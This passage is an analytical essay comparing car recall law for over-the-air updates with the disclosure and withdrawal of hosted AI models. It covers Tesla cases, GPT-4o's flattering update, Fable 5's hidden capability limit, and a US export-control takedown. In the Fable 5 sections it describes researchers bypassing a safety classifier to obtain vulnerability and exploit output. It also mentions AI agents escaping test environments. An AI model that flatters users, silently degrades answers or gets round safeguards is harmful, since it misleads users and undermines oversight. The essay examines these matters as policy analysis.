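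Finally, someone other than the maker has to check whether the fix worked. Waymo considered its fix a success in December 2025, but evidence to the contrary came from a school district's cameras. Hosted models have no equivalent source of outside evidence, because the conversations are on the developer's own servers. Outsiders also usually can't compare the new version with the one it replaced, as with GPT-4o. A developer could make that comparison possible fairly cheaply by keeping the withdrawn version available to a few independent testers.

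Even a regulator's decision to close a case is weaker evidence that a fix worked than it may seem. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Tesla had sent out several software fixes, and the incidents were rare and minor. But the agency said that closing the case did not mean it had found no safety defect, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Any such check also applies only to the software running at the time, and the maker can send out a new version soon afterward.

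## When a software fix must be declared as a recall

Tesla declared a recall over Autopilot, and Waymo declared one over its school bus fault even though it had already updated every car. These declarations described the defects in writing, which allowed NHTSA to question the remedies. US carmakers must declare safety defects, although Tesla has objected to the word "recall" and has not declared every update that made its cars safer. Developers of hosted models have much weaker duties.

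### The argument over the word

In September 2022, Tesla recalled 1.1 million cars whose windows could pinch someone too hard before reversing. The remedy was an over-the-air update (InsideEVs, *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls*). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the terminology was "outdated & inaccurate". He objected again in February 2023, when Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars over Full Self-Driving Beta. He wrote that using the word "recall" for an over-the-air update was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" (The Hill, *Musk says calling NHTSA Tesla action a recall 'flat wrong'*). According to Fortune (2023), he was agreeing with a user who wanted separate terms for physical recalls and over-the-air updates, because an update does not require taking the car anywhere.

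Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla shareholder, petitioned NHTSA to stop classifying over-the-air updates as recalls and to end paper notices, which often arrive months after the update. Tesla had recently recalled 2.2 million cars because the lettering on some warning lights was too small. An update enlarged it, and paper notices went out to owners about two months later, according to Teslarati's *This petition urges the NHTSA to stop calling OTA updates ‘recalls’*. A headline about two million recalled cars does suggest a more serious defect than small lettering. Owners who keep getting letters about faults their cars no longer have may also stop opening them, and so miss one about a defect that still needs repair, such as a faulty air bag.

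NHTSA holds that a defect requires a recall, however the maker repairs it. A spokesperson told Teslarati that a recall notice acknowledges the defect "regardless of the manner of the repair", and that owners need to know about an over-the-air remedy in case the download fails or the remedy is inadequate. The Autopilot recall gave reason for both concerns.

George Ball, who studies product recalls at Indiana University, thought NHTSA would resist a milder term such as "soft recall". He told Teslarati in *Tesla’s software fixes, the NHTSA’s status quo, and an impending need* that such a term would imply less danger and bring the company less scrutiny, although some of Tesla's updates repaired serious defects. EU law similarly bars recall notices for ordinary consumer products from using words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary" that could make the risk seem smaller. The EU's AI Act defines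 the recall of an AI system to include disabling it, so a recall doesn't require anything to be sent back.

Musk has a point about the ordinary meaning of "recall", but a new name would not justify dropping the duties, and the petition asked to change both the name and the duties. Ball suggested that carmakers send every update to NHTSA and label it minor or major. Major safety updates would count as recalls, and the agency would audit the labels. This would address the main weakness of the present system, which is that the carmaker usually decides whether an update repairs a safety defect.

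Support for paper recall letters is weakening. In May 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would allow makers to send recall notices by email and other digital means, according to ASA's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee Passes Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* (2026). NHTSA is also considering more flexible notices and is taking public comments until December 5, 2026. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency still regulates over-the-air recalls the same way as other recalls, 凤凰网's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026) reports.

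### The emergency light update

Well before Musk's posts, NHTSA (2016) issued guidance on how its enforcement powers apply to automated safety technologies, including self-driving cars. The first prominent dispute over an undeclared update came five years later.

In late September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that let them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. If Autopilot was on, the car would then warn the driver and slow down. NHTSA had begun investigating Tesla crashes with stationary emergency vehicles the month before, but Tesla did not file a recall for the update.

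On October 12, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that any manufacturer whose over-the-air update "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk" must also file a recall notice. It added that the five working days for filing run from when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. By this reading, a company can't extend the deadline by putting off its own decision about the defect. The agency posted the letter on its website the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021).

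NHTSA asked for a chronology of the events that led to the update, including any incidents that prompted it. It also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons were. For each crash already under investigation, Tesla had to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome. If Tesla answered that the new software would have prevented several crashes, it would be harder for the company to argue that nothing was wrong with the old software. Failure to answer could cost Tesla $22,992 a day, up to about $115 million.

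InsideEVs pointed out at the time that Tesla could still reply that it was improving Autopilot step by step, as it always had, and that there had never been a defect to repair. This objection is serious because almost any safety improvement makes the previous version look worse, and a manufacturer that had to declare a recall after every improvement might make fewer improvements. The legal test is therefore whether the old version posed an unreasonable risk, not whether the new one is safer. A US appeals court held in 1975 that a vehicle component is defective if it has a significant, meaning more than negligible, number of failures in normal operation. That test works well for wheels that break but is harder to apply to a driver-assistance system that does not recognize a fire engine at night, because someone first has to decide whether the system was supposed to recognize it.

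Tesla doesn't appear to have filed a recall for the emergency light update. But two weeks after the letter it declared a recall over the false braking in Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3. The letter may well have influenced that decision, though Tesla did not give it as a reason.

NHTSA did not investigate every suspected hidden repair. A petitioner alleged that Tesla was using updates to the Model S and Model X to "mask and cover-up" a battery problem after several fires. NHTSA rejected the request in its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), published a week before the agency wrote to Tesla about the emergency lights.

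### Heavy steering and minor crashes

Tesla's power steering recall shows how late a declaration can come. In certain 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars, excess voltage could damage a circuit board in the steering system. The driver could then lose power assistance once the car stopped, and the steering would stay heavy when the car moved again. Tesla began looking into complaints in spring 2023, and NHTSA opened an investigation that July. On October 19, Tesla began sending out software that prevents the damage.

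Tesla did not call this a recall until 2025. A regulator outside the United States opened an inquiry in December 2023 and eventually concluded that the fault required one. On January 16, 2025, Tesla decided to recall the cars in every affected market "to avoid confusion for our customers" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092*, 2025). The US recall covered 376,241 cars. Tesla reported 3,012 warranty claims and 570 field reports that might be related, and no known crashes. By then 99% of the cars had the software, and Tesla planned to mail the owners' letters on March 25, about 17 months after the update began.

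Tesla said that NHTSA's investigation, which was still open, had not prompted the recall, according to Quartz. The agency closed the investigation in 2026 and cited the recall. American owners therefore got a recall declaration largely because an official in another country had insisted on one. Otherwise, NHTSA might have reached the same result later or closed the case because of the update.

NHTSA did close a case that way in April 2026, when it ended its investigation of Actually Smart Summon, the Tesla feature for moving a parked car by phone. The agency had opened the investigation on January 6, 2025, and counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among an estimated 2,585,000 cars. Tesla reported 142 of the incidents, and the other 17 came from complaints to the agency. The cars had hit gates, short posts and neighboring vehicles. In two cases, snow had covered the front cameras and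 the software had failed to detect it.

Tesla released six updates during the investigation. Four, in January 2025, improved how the cars detect blocked cameras, and the last two, in February and November, improved how they recognize gates and other objects. None of the incidents had caused a reported injury, and NHTSA closed the case without a recall but reserved the right to act again, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026).

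Both outcomes fit a test of unreasonable risk, even though the steering fault had no known crashes and was recalled, while the Summon fault had 97 and was not. A crash at walking speed in a parking lot is unlikely to kill anyone, whereas a driver surprised by heavy steering may be turning across traffic. The steering problem was also much more common. Tesla had about eight warranty claims for every 1,000 affected cars, against about six Summon incidents for every 100,000, although many owners may seldom have used Summon. The two cases do little to show where NHTSA would set the threshold for a recall, because Tesla declared the steering recall before the agency had ruled on it.

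### What a declaration adds

Most owners in these recalls already had the fix when the recall was declared. In May 2026, Tesla recalled 218,868 cars because their rearview camera image could appear late. NewsGhana's *Tesla Recalls 218,000 Vehicles Over Rearview Camera Delay* reports that over 99.92% already had the corrected software, which leaves fewer than about 175 cars without it.

The notice still helps people whose cars have the update. A driver whose steering turned heavy in 2023 learns that it was a known fault. Someone whose steering board had already failed learns that the software alone may not be enough, because it prevents the damage but presumably cannot repair a broken board. Unlike an unexplained update, the declaration also gives owners a legal right to an adequate remedy.

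The filing creates a public record. Anyone can read how many warranty claims Tesla had received about the steering and when it started its own inquiry, and a used-car buyer can check a particular car for open recalls. NHTSA also requires makers to submit what they tell owners and dealers about any update that corrects a defect, even one unrelated to safety. This gives the agency a more limited record of some repairs that were not declared as recalls, but only if the maker tells owners or dealers about them.

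A recall also requires the manufacturer to publish quarterly figures on how many cars have received the fix. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026), 375,713 of the 376,241 cars had the steering software by the end of March 2026, and 528 did not. NHTSA states that owners of the affected cars received all six Summon updates, but Tesla has no duty to publish quarterly figures for those updates.

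Finally, a maker that declares a recall must name a defect and promise a remedy, and NHTSA can open a recall query if the remedy does not match the defect. By contrast, if Summon crashes became more common, the agency could investigate again, but it would first have to establish that there was a safety defect. Once a maker has declared a recall, it must complete it even if it denies that there is a safety risk. When Tesla made such a denial in another filing, NHTSA replied that this had "no force or effect" on the company's duty to complete the recall. However, a declaration covers only what the maker includes in it, so NHTSA asked about the updates that Tesla had kept separate from its Autopilot remedy.

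### Undeclared changes to hosted models

OpenAI did not announce the flattering version of GPT-4o in advance, and its release note described subtle changes in the model's responses as improvements. The company later admitted that its notes contained too little information. It explained the rollback publicly, but no recall law required it to contact the people who had used the faulty version. Anyone who had taken the model's advice and didn't follow technology news could easily have missed the explanation.

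A developer can also weaken a model on purpose without telling the user. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it limited the model's help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. The restrictions on cybersecurity and biology openly redirected users to a weaker model, but on AI development Fable gave worse answers without any sign to the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

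Researchers found the paragraph within hours and accused Anthropic of secret sabotage. By the next day the company had apologized and decided to make the limit visible, but it kept the restriction. Visibility matters because a user who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may conclude that the idea itself was bad instead of looking for help elsewhere.

Testing would have been a poor way to discover the limit. Anthropic estimated that it affected 0.03% of requests. A tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have met it at least once with a probability of

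$$1 - 0.9997^{1000} \approx 26\%$$

and would then have had to recognize that the answer was worse than it should have been. Critics knew about it so soon because Anthropic had written it down.

Version names reflect only some of the changes developers make. A business customer can tell from a dated name which weights it is using, but usually not which system prompt or classifiers the developer uses with them. By OpenAI's count, it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT under that name in less than a year. A prompt edit can also change a chatbot overnight under the same name. In May 2025, an unauthorized edit to the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

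Developers have published release notes more regularly since then, and Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its apps. Developers still choose what to include. Release notes for a warmer or more capable model typically describe what is new, which does not help someone who needs to know what was wrong with the old one.

Some developers also publish incident reports, and the better ones are about as informative as a carmaker's filing. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. But Anthropic published this voluntarily, after users had complained for weeks. Goldman notes that earlier in 2026, developers also complained that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

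Outsiders can sometimes detect an undeclared change statistically. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sampled answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and compared them with answers from Meta's published weights. Eleven services gave measurably different answers. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders can compare its current answers only with ones they saved earlier. A difference then shows that something changed, but not whether the developer repaired a fault or introduced one.

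### What AI laws require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

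The act requires a report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. Signatories must also update the safety report they give the AI Office if a change to the model undermines the report's conclusions. Neither the incident report nor the safety report goes to users.

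The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, are closer to a recall. A provider that finds its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organizations that use it. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths caused by tampering with a model's weights or losing control of the model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury,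 the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only anonymous summaries.

The California law also requires a developer to publish a report on its website when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but it does not define that phrase. A separate California law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data when they release or substantially modify a generative AI system. That law defines substantial modification to include retraining that materially changes how the system performs. An update like the one to GPT-4o could well qualify, in which case OpenAI would have to describe the training data but would not have to disclose the model's flattery.

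New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it takes effect only on January 1, 2027.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who must be told | Deadline | Direct notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car recall law | Safety defect or failure to meet a standard | NHTSA, owners and dealers | 5 working days for NHTSA; 60 more days for owners | Yes |
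| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| California frontier AI law | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger, to an appropriate authority | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours | No |

The AI laws differ from car recall law most in what triggers a report. A carmaker has to report a defect that could hurt someone, even if it has not done so yet. Tesla's steering recall, for example, involved no known crash. The AI laws generally require a report only when harm has already happened or there is evidence of a catastrophic danger. In California, a developer would not have to report an update merely because it flattered hundreds of millions of people. In the EU, the developer would have to report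 it if it led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, but only after learning of the case and connecting it to the model.

European consumer law comes closer to requiring notice to users. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company must tell consumers about updates that keep a service in line with their contract. If it makes other changes that leave them noticeably worse off, it must usually warn them in advance and let them cancel. A European subscriber could therefore have a right to advance notice that a chatbot will lose a feature. But the company does not have to describe a safety defect, report the update to a regulator, or count how many affected users received the notice.

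## Who can order a hosted model withdrawn

Reporting duties do little good if a developer knows about a dangerous fault and decides to leave the model running. A developer with server-side control can switch its model off within hours, but anyone else needs legal authority to make it do so. Congress gave NHTSA the authority to order car recalls but has passed no similar law for hosted models. When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 taken down in June 2026, it used export controls.

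### How NHTSA compels a carmaker

NHTSA can order a recall against the maker's will, but only after an initial decision and a public meeting where the maker and others can respond. If the maker ignores the order, the Justice Department has to sue to enforce it, and a federal judge hears evidence from both sides and decides whether the defect exists. During the case, NHTSA can make the maker send owners a provisional notice that the government has found a defect and the maker disputes it, with instructions for reducing the risk.

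The government sometimes loses recall cases in court. In 1983 it sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars whose rear wheels, it argued, locked too easily under braking. A judge ruled for GM in 1987, and an appeals court agreed the next year. In 1998 the same appeals court overturned an order to recall some 91,000 Chryslers that had failed a seat belt test, because NHTSA had never made clear how it would set up the test.

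Even the steps before a lawsuit can take years. In April 2023, NHTSA asked the supplier ARC Automotive to recall tens of millions of air bag inflators that could explode. ARC refused, and more than a year later the agency had made only an initial decision.

NHTSA therefore has good reason to negotiate, and so do carmakers. A maker that keeps quiet about a known safety defect risks penalties of more than $100 million. A public fight with a safety regulator also puts off buyers and helps injured people who sue. As a result, makers file nearly all recalls themselves, including those that NHTSA has pressed for, such as Tesla's Autopilot recall. The threat of an order probably leads to more recalls than actual orders do.

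### The order against Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The two products share one model, which is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of these safeguards, and the government learned of it.

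On Friday, June 12, officials asked Anthropic to take both models down. A source at the company said the call came at 1 p.m. Eastern time, with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the "national security threat", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official said officials tried for hours to persuade the company, without success.

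Anthropic says it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick now required Anthropic to have a license to export either model, and he counted any use by a foreign national as an export, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the letter.

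CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Outsiders can't verify that claim, but it is easy to believe, because an account usually comes with an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which reveals citizenship. Under the export rules, a French engineer in Boston with permanent residence could have kept using Fable 5, while a French colleague on a temporary visa could not.

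*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) gives the results of a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute that evening. The script received an answer at 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. This is one user's account, but Axios also reports that access ended at about 10 p.m.

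### The government's case and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put the consumer product ahead of safety. In his letter, Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models.

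Unnamed officials went further in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5 users the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If that is right, the case for acting the same day was strong, because people at six companies already knew how to get dangerous help from a product anyone could sign up for, and the developer would not withdraw it.

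Anthropic disputed nearly every part of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to narrow bypasses like this one, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach that Friday.

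Anthropic gave more detail after it had had Amazon's report for two weeks. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It described the work as routine cyber defense, which Fable's classifiers block only as a precaution.

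If those tests are sound, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from an attacker. But Anthropic is the only source for them, and it had a great deal of money at stake. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this too is Anthropic's account. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, which carries some weight, although it is unclear how many of them had seen the evidence.

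Government officials differed on when the controls should end. Sacks said they should end once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Sacks's condition concerns a defect in the product, while the official's would apply to any model that is very good at hacking, however well its safeguards work. Anthropic could have done nothing to meet the official's condition.

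Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce office that handles export controls, later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI makes such assessments. CAISI would then have both provided the assessment behind the order and, if Anthropic reports its view correctly, praised the original safeguards. These positions are compatible, because safeguards can be unusually strong and still not strong enough for a model this capable.

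### How Fable 5 came back

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

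Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate. Even a low rate can add up. Suppose that one request in 10,000 uses the technique, and that the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block

$$0.99 \times 100 = 99 \ \text{attacks} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999 \ \text{harmless requests}$$

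About 99% of the blocked requests would then be harmless. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever attacks are rare, which is why Anthropic promised to keep refining the classifier after the model's return.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. It wasn't immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials, according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own products from July 1, and access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow.

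### A fast order on uncertain legal ground

The episode strongly demonstrates server-side control. The government got a product off the market in under five hours, whereas NHTSA can spend years trying to get a recall from an unwilling manufacturer. The suspension could also be fully reversed once Anthropic had a new classifier and the government's permission.

But the order was poorly suited to the problem. The bypass concerned hacking, yet users also lost the model for translation, legal drafting and everything else. Lutnick had restricted only foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart, an American who knew the technique could lawfully have kept using it. A product safety order would more naturally have required the developer to block the dangerous use for everyone and keep the model available for other uses.

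Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The government normally uses such letters for goods like advanced chips. The letters take effect at once, with no public comment. He relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

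The main legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends Fable 5 a question. The weights stay on the server, and only the answer leaves it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

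The department could answer that distillation lets a foreign competitor copy much of a model's ability, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He sees the weights as the clearest case of an exportable technology, but notes that controlling them would not affect ordinary users and would mainly lock out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem.

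No court has settled whether the government can order a hosted model withdrawn. Legion, a US legal technology company with software developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23 after losing access to Fable 5 (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Legion dropped the case in early July because the government had rescinded the order, according to Sawicki (2026), *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. An 18-day suspension will often end before a judge can rule on it, so the government could use the same legal theory again without having to defend it in court.

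Anthropic had none of the protections a carmaker has. Nobody published the evidence or held a hearing, and Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that license applications get. The lack of a hearing mattered more because the administration was already in a dispute with the company. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and in August a federal judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That ruling doesn't show that the June order was also retaliation. But a company that suspects retaliation has little reason to accept an order when it can't see the evidence, and the public can't tell whether the company or the government is right.

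In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Like carmakers, AI developers may now agree to requests because an order could follow. Unlike AI developers, however, carmakers know roughly what NHTSA would have to prove.

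### What else US law offers

Export controls are poorly suited to most faults. Lutnick could plausibly link a hacking bypass to foreign spies, but nobody could have made that link for a chatbot that flattered its users. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The president's executive order of June 2 set up voluntary testing before release and ruled out mandatory licensing.

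The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, can go further than a suspension. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. If a developer refused to settle, the FTC would have to prove its case before a judge. To show that a practice is unfair, it must prove that the practice causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A sufficiently harmful chatbot might meet that test, but a ruling would probably take months or years.

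State laws mostly rely on penalties. For example, California's frontier AI law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, but it does not let the state order a model withdrawn.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off a system after certain incidents. Developers that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

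By that description, the bill might not have covered Fable 5. It applies to systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is probably how Amazon's researchers found the bypass. The sponsors seem to have had in mind an established product that causes damage. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects more broadly that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

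### Recall and withdrawal in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines both withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal means preventing an AI system that is still in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall means getting back a system that a provider has already supplied to "deployers", taking it out of service or disabling its use. A company that sells software on discs could withdraw the unsold copies without recalling the sold ones. A hosted model has no unsold stock, so a developer that switches it off withdraws and recalls it at the same time.

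The act defines recall in terms of deployers, a group that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the definition treats switching off a chatbot as a recall for the law firms that use it, but not for someone who asks it for advice at home.

If a provider fails in its duty to correct or recall a high-risk system, a national authority can require the provider to act within 15 working days at most. If the provider still refuses, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system. This power is similar to NHTSA's and, on paper, faster, but the authorities have few violations to act on for now because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

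The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5, since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes this change as the end of the grace period. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also ask the developer to comply with the AI Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

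The procedure has more safeguards than Lutnick's letter. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission's AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, much as NHTSA negotiates recalls with carmakers. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding, which is an advantage over NHTSA's process.

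By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall any general-purpose model, and had only asked for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about cases in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that formal investigations were possible. The Commission had been regulating these models for only four months and was some way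 from ordering a recall, since it didn't yet know how many incidents had occurred.

A newer EU rule may lead to withdrawals sooner. Since December 2, companies may not offer AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A regulator doesn't have to assess how risky such a system is, because the act bans it outright.

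### When the developer is in another country

Users in Europe and Canada lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington in which their own governments had no part. A developer's home government has power over the company's offices, staff and bank accounts, so its order can affect users everywhere, while a foreign regulator can usually affect only the service in its own territory.

US car law gives regulators ways to act against foreign manufacturers. A foreign carmaker that sells in the United States must name an agent there to receive legal papers, an importer takes on the duties of a manufacturer, and customs officers can stop cars at the port. The EU AI Act has some similar rules. It applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and most foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative there. But customs officers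 can't stop a hosted model, because it never passes through a port.

A foreign regulator can still get results quickly if the developer wants to stay in the market. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The regulator again relied on a law written for another purpose.

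The Italian order was much easier to apply precisely than Lutnick's, because a user's internet address usually shows what country they are in, though people can disguise it, but not their citizenship. If Lutnick had restricted only exports, and not access by foreigners inside the United States, Anthropic could probably have kept Fable 5 running for most Americans.

Regulators have a harder time with a developer that doesn't care about their market. In January 2025 the same Italian authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the company's website reportedly remained accessible. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google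 as illegal content. The regulators were now putting pressure on app stores, which have staff and revenue in Europe, because they couldn't get DeepSeek to comply. App stores can stop new downloads of an app, but they have no control over a website or over the weights that DeepSeek had published.

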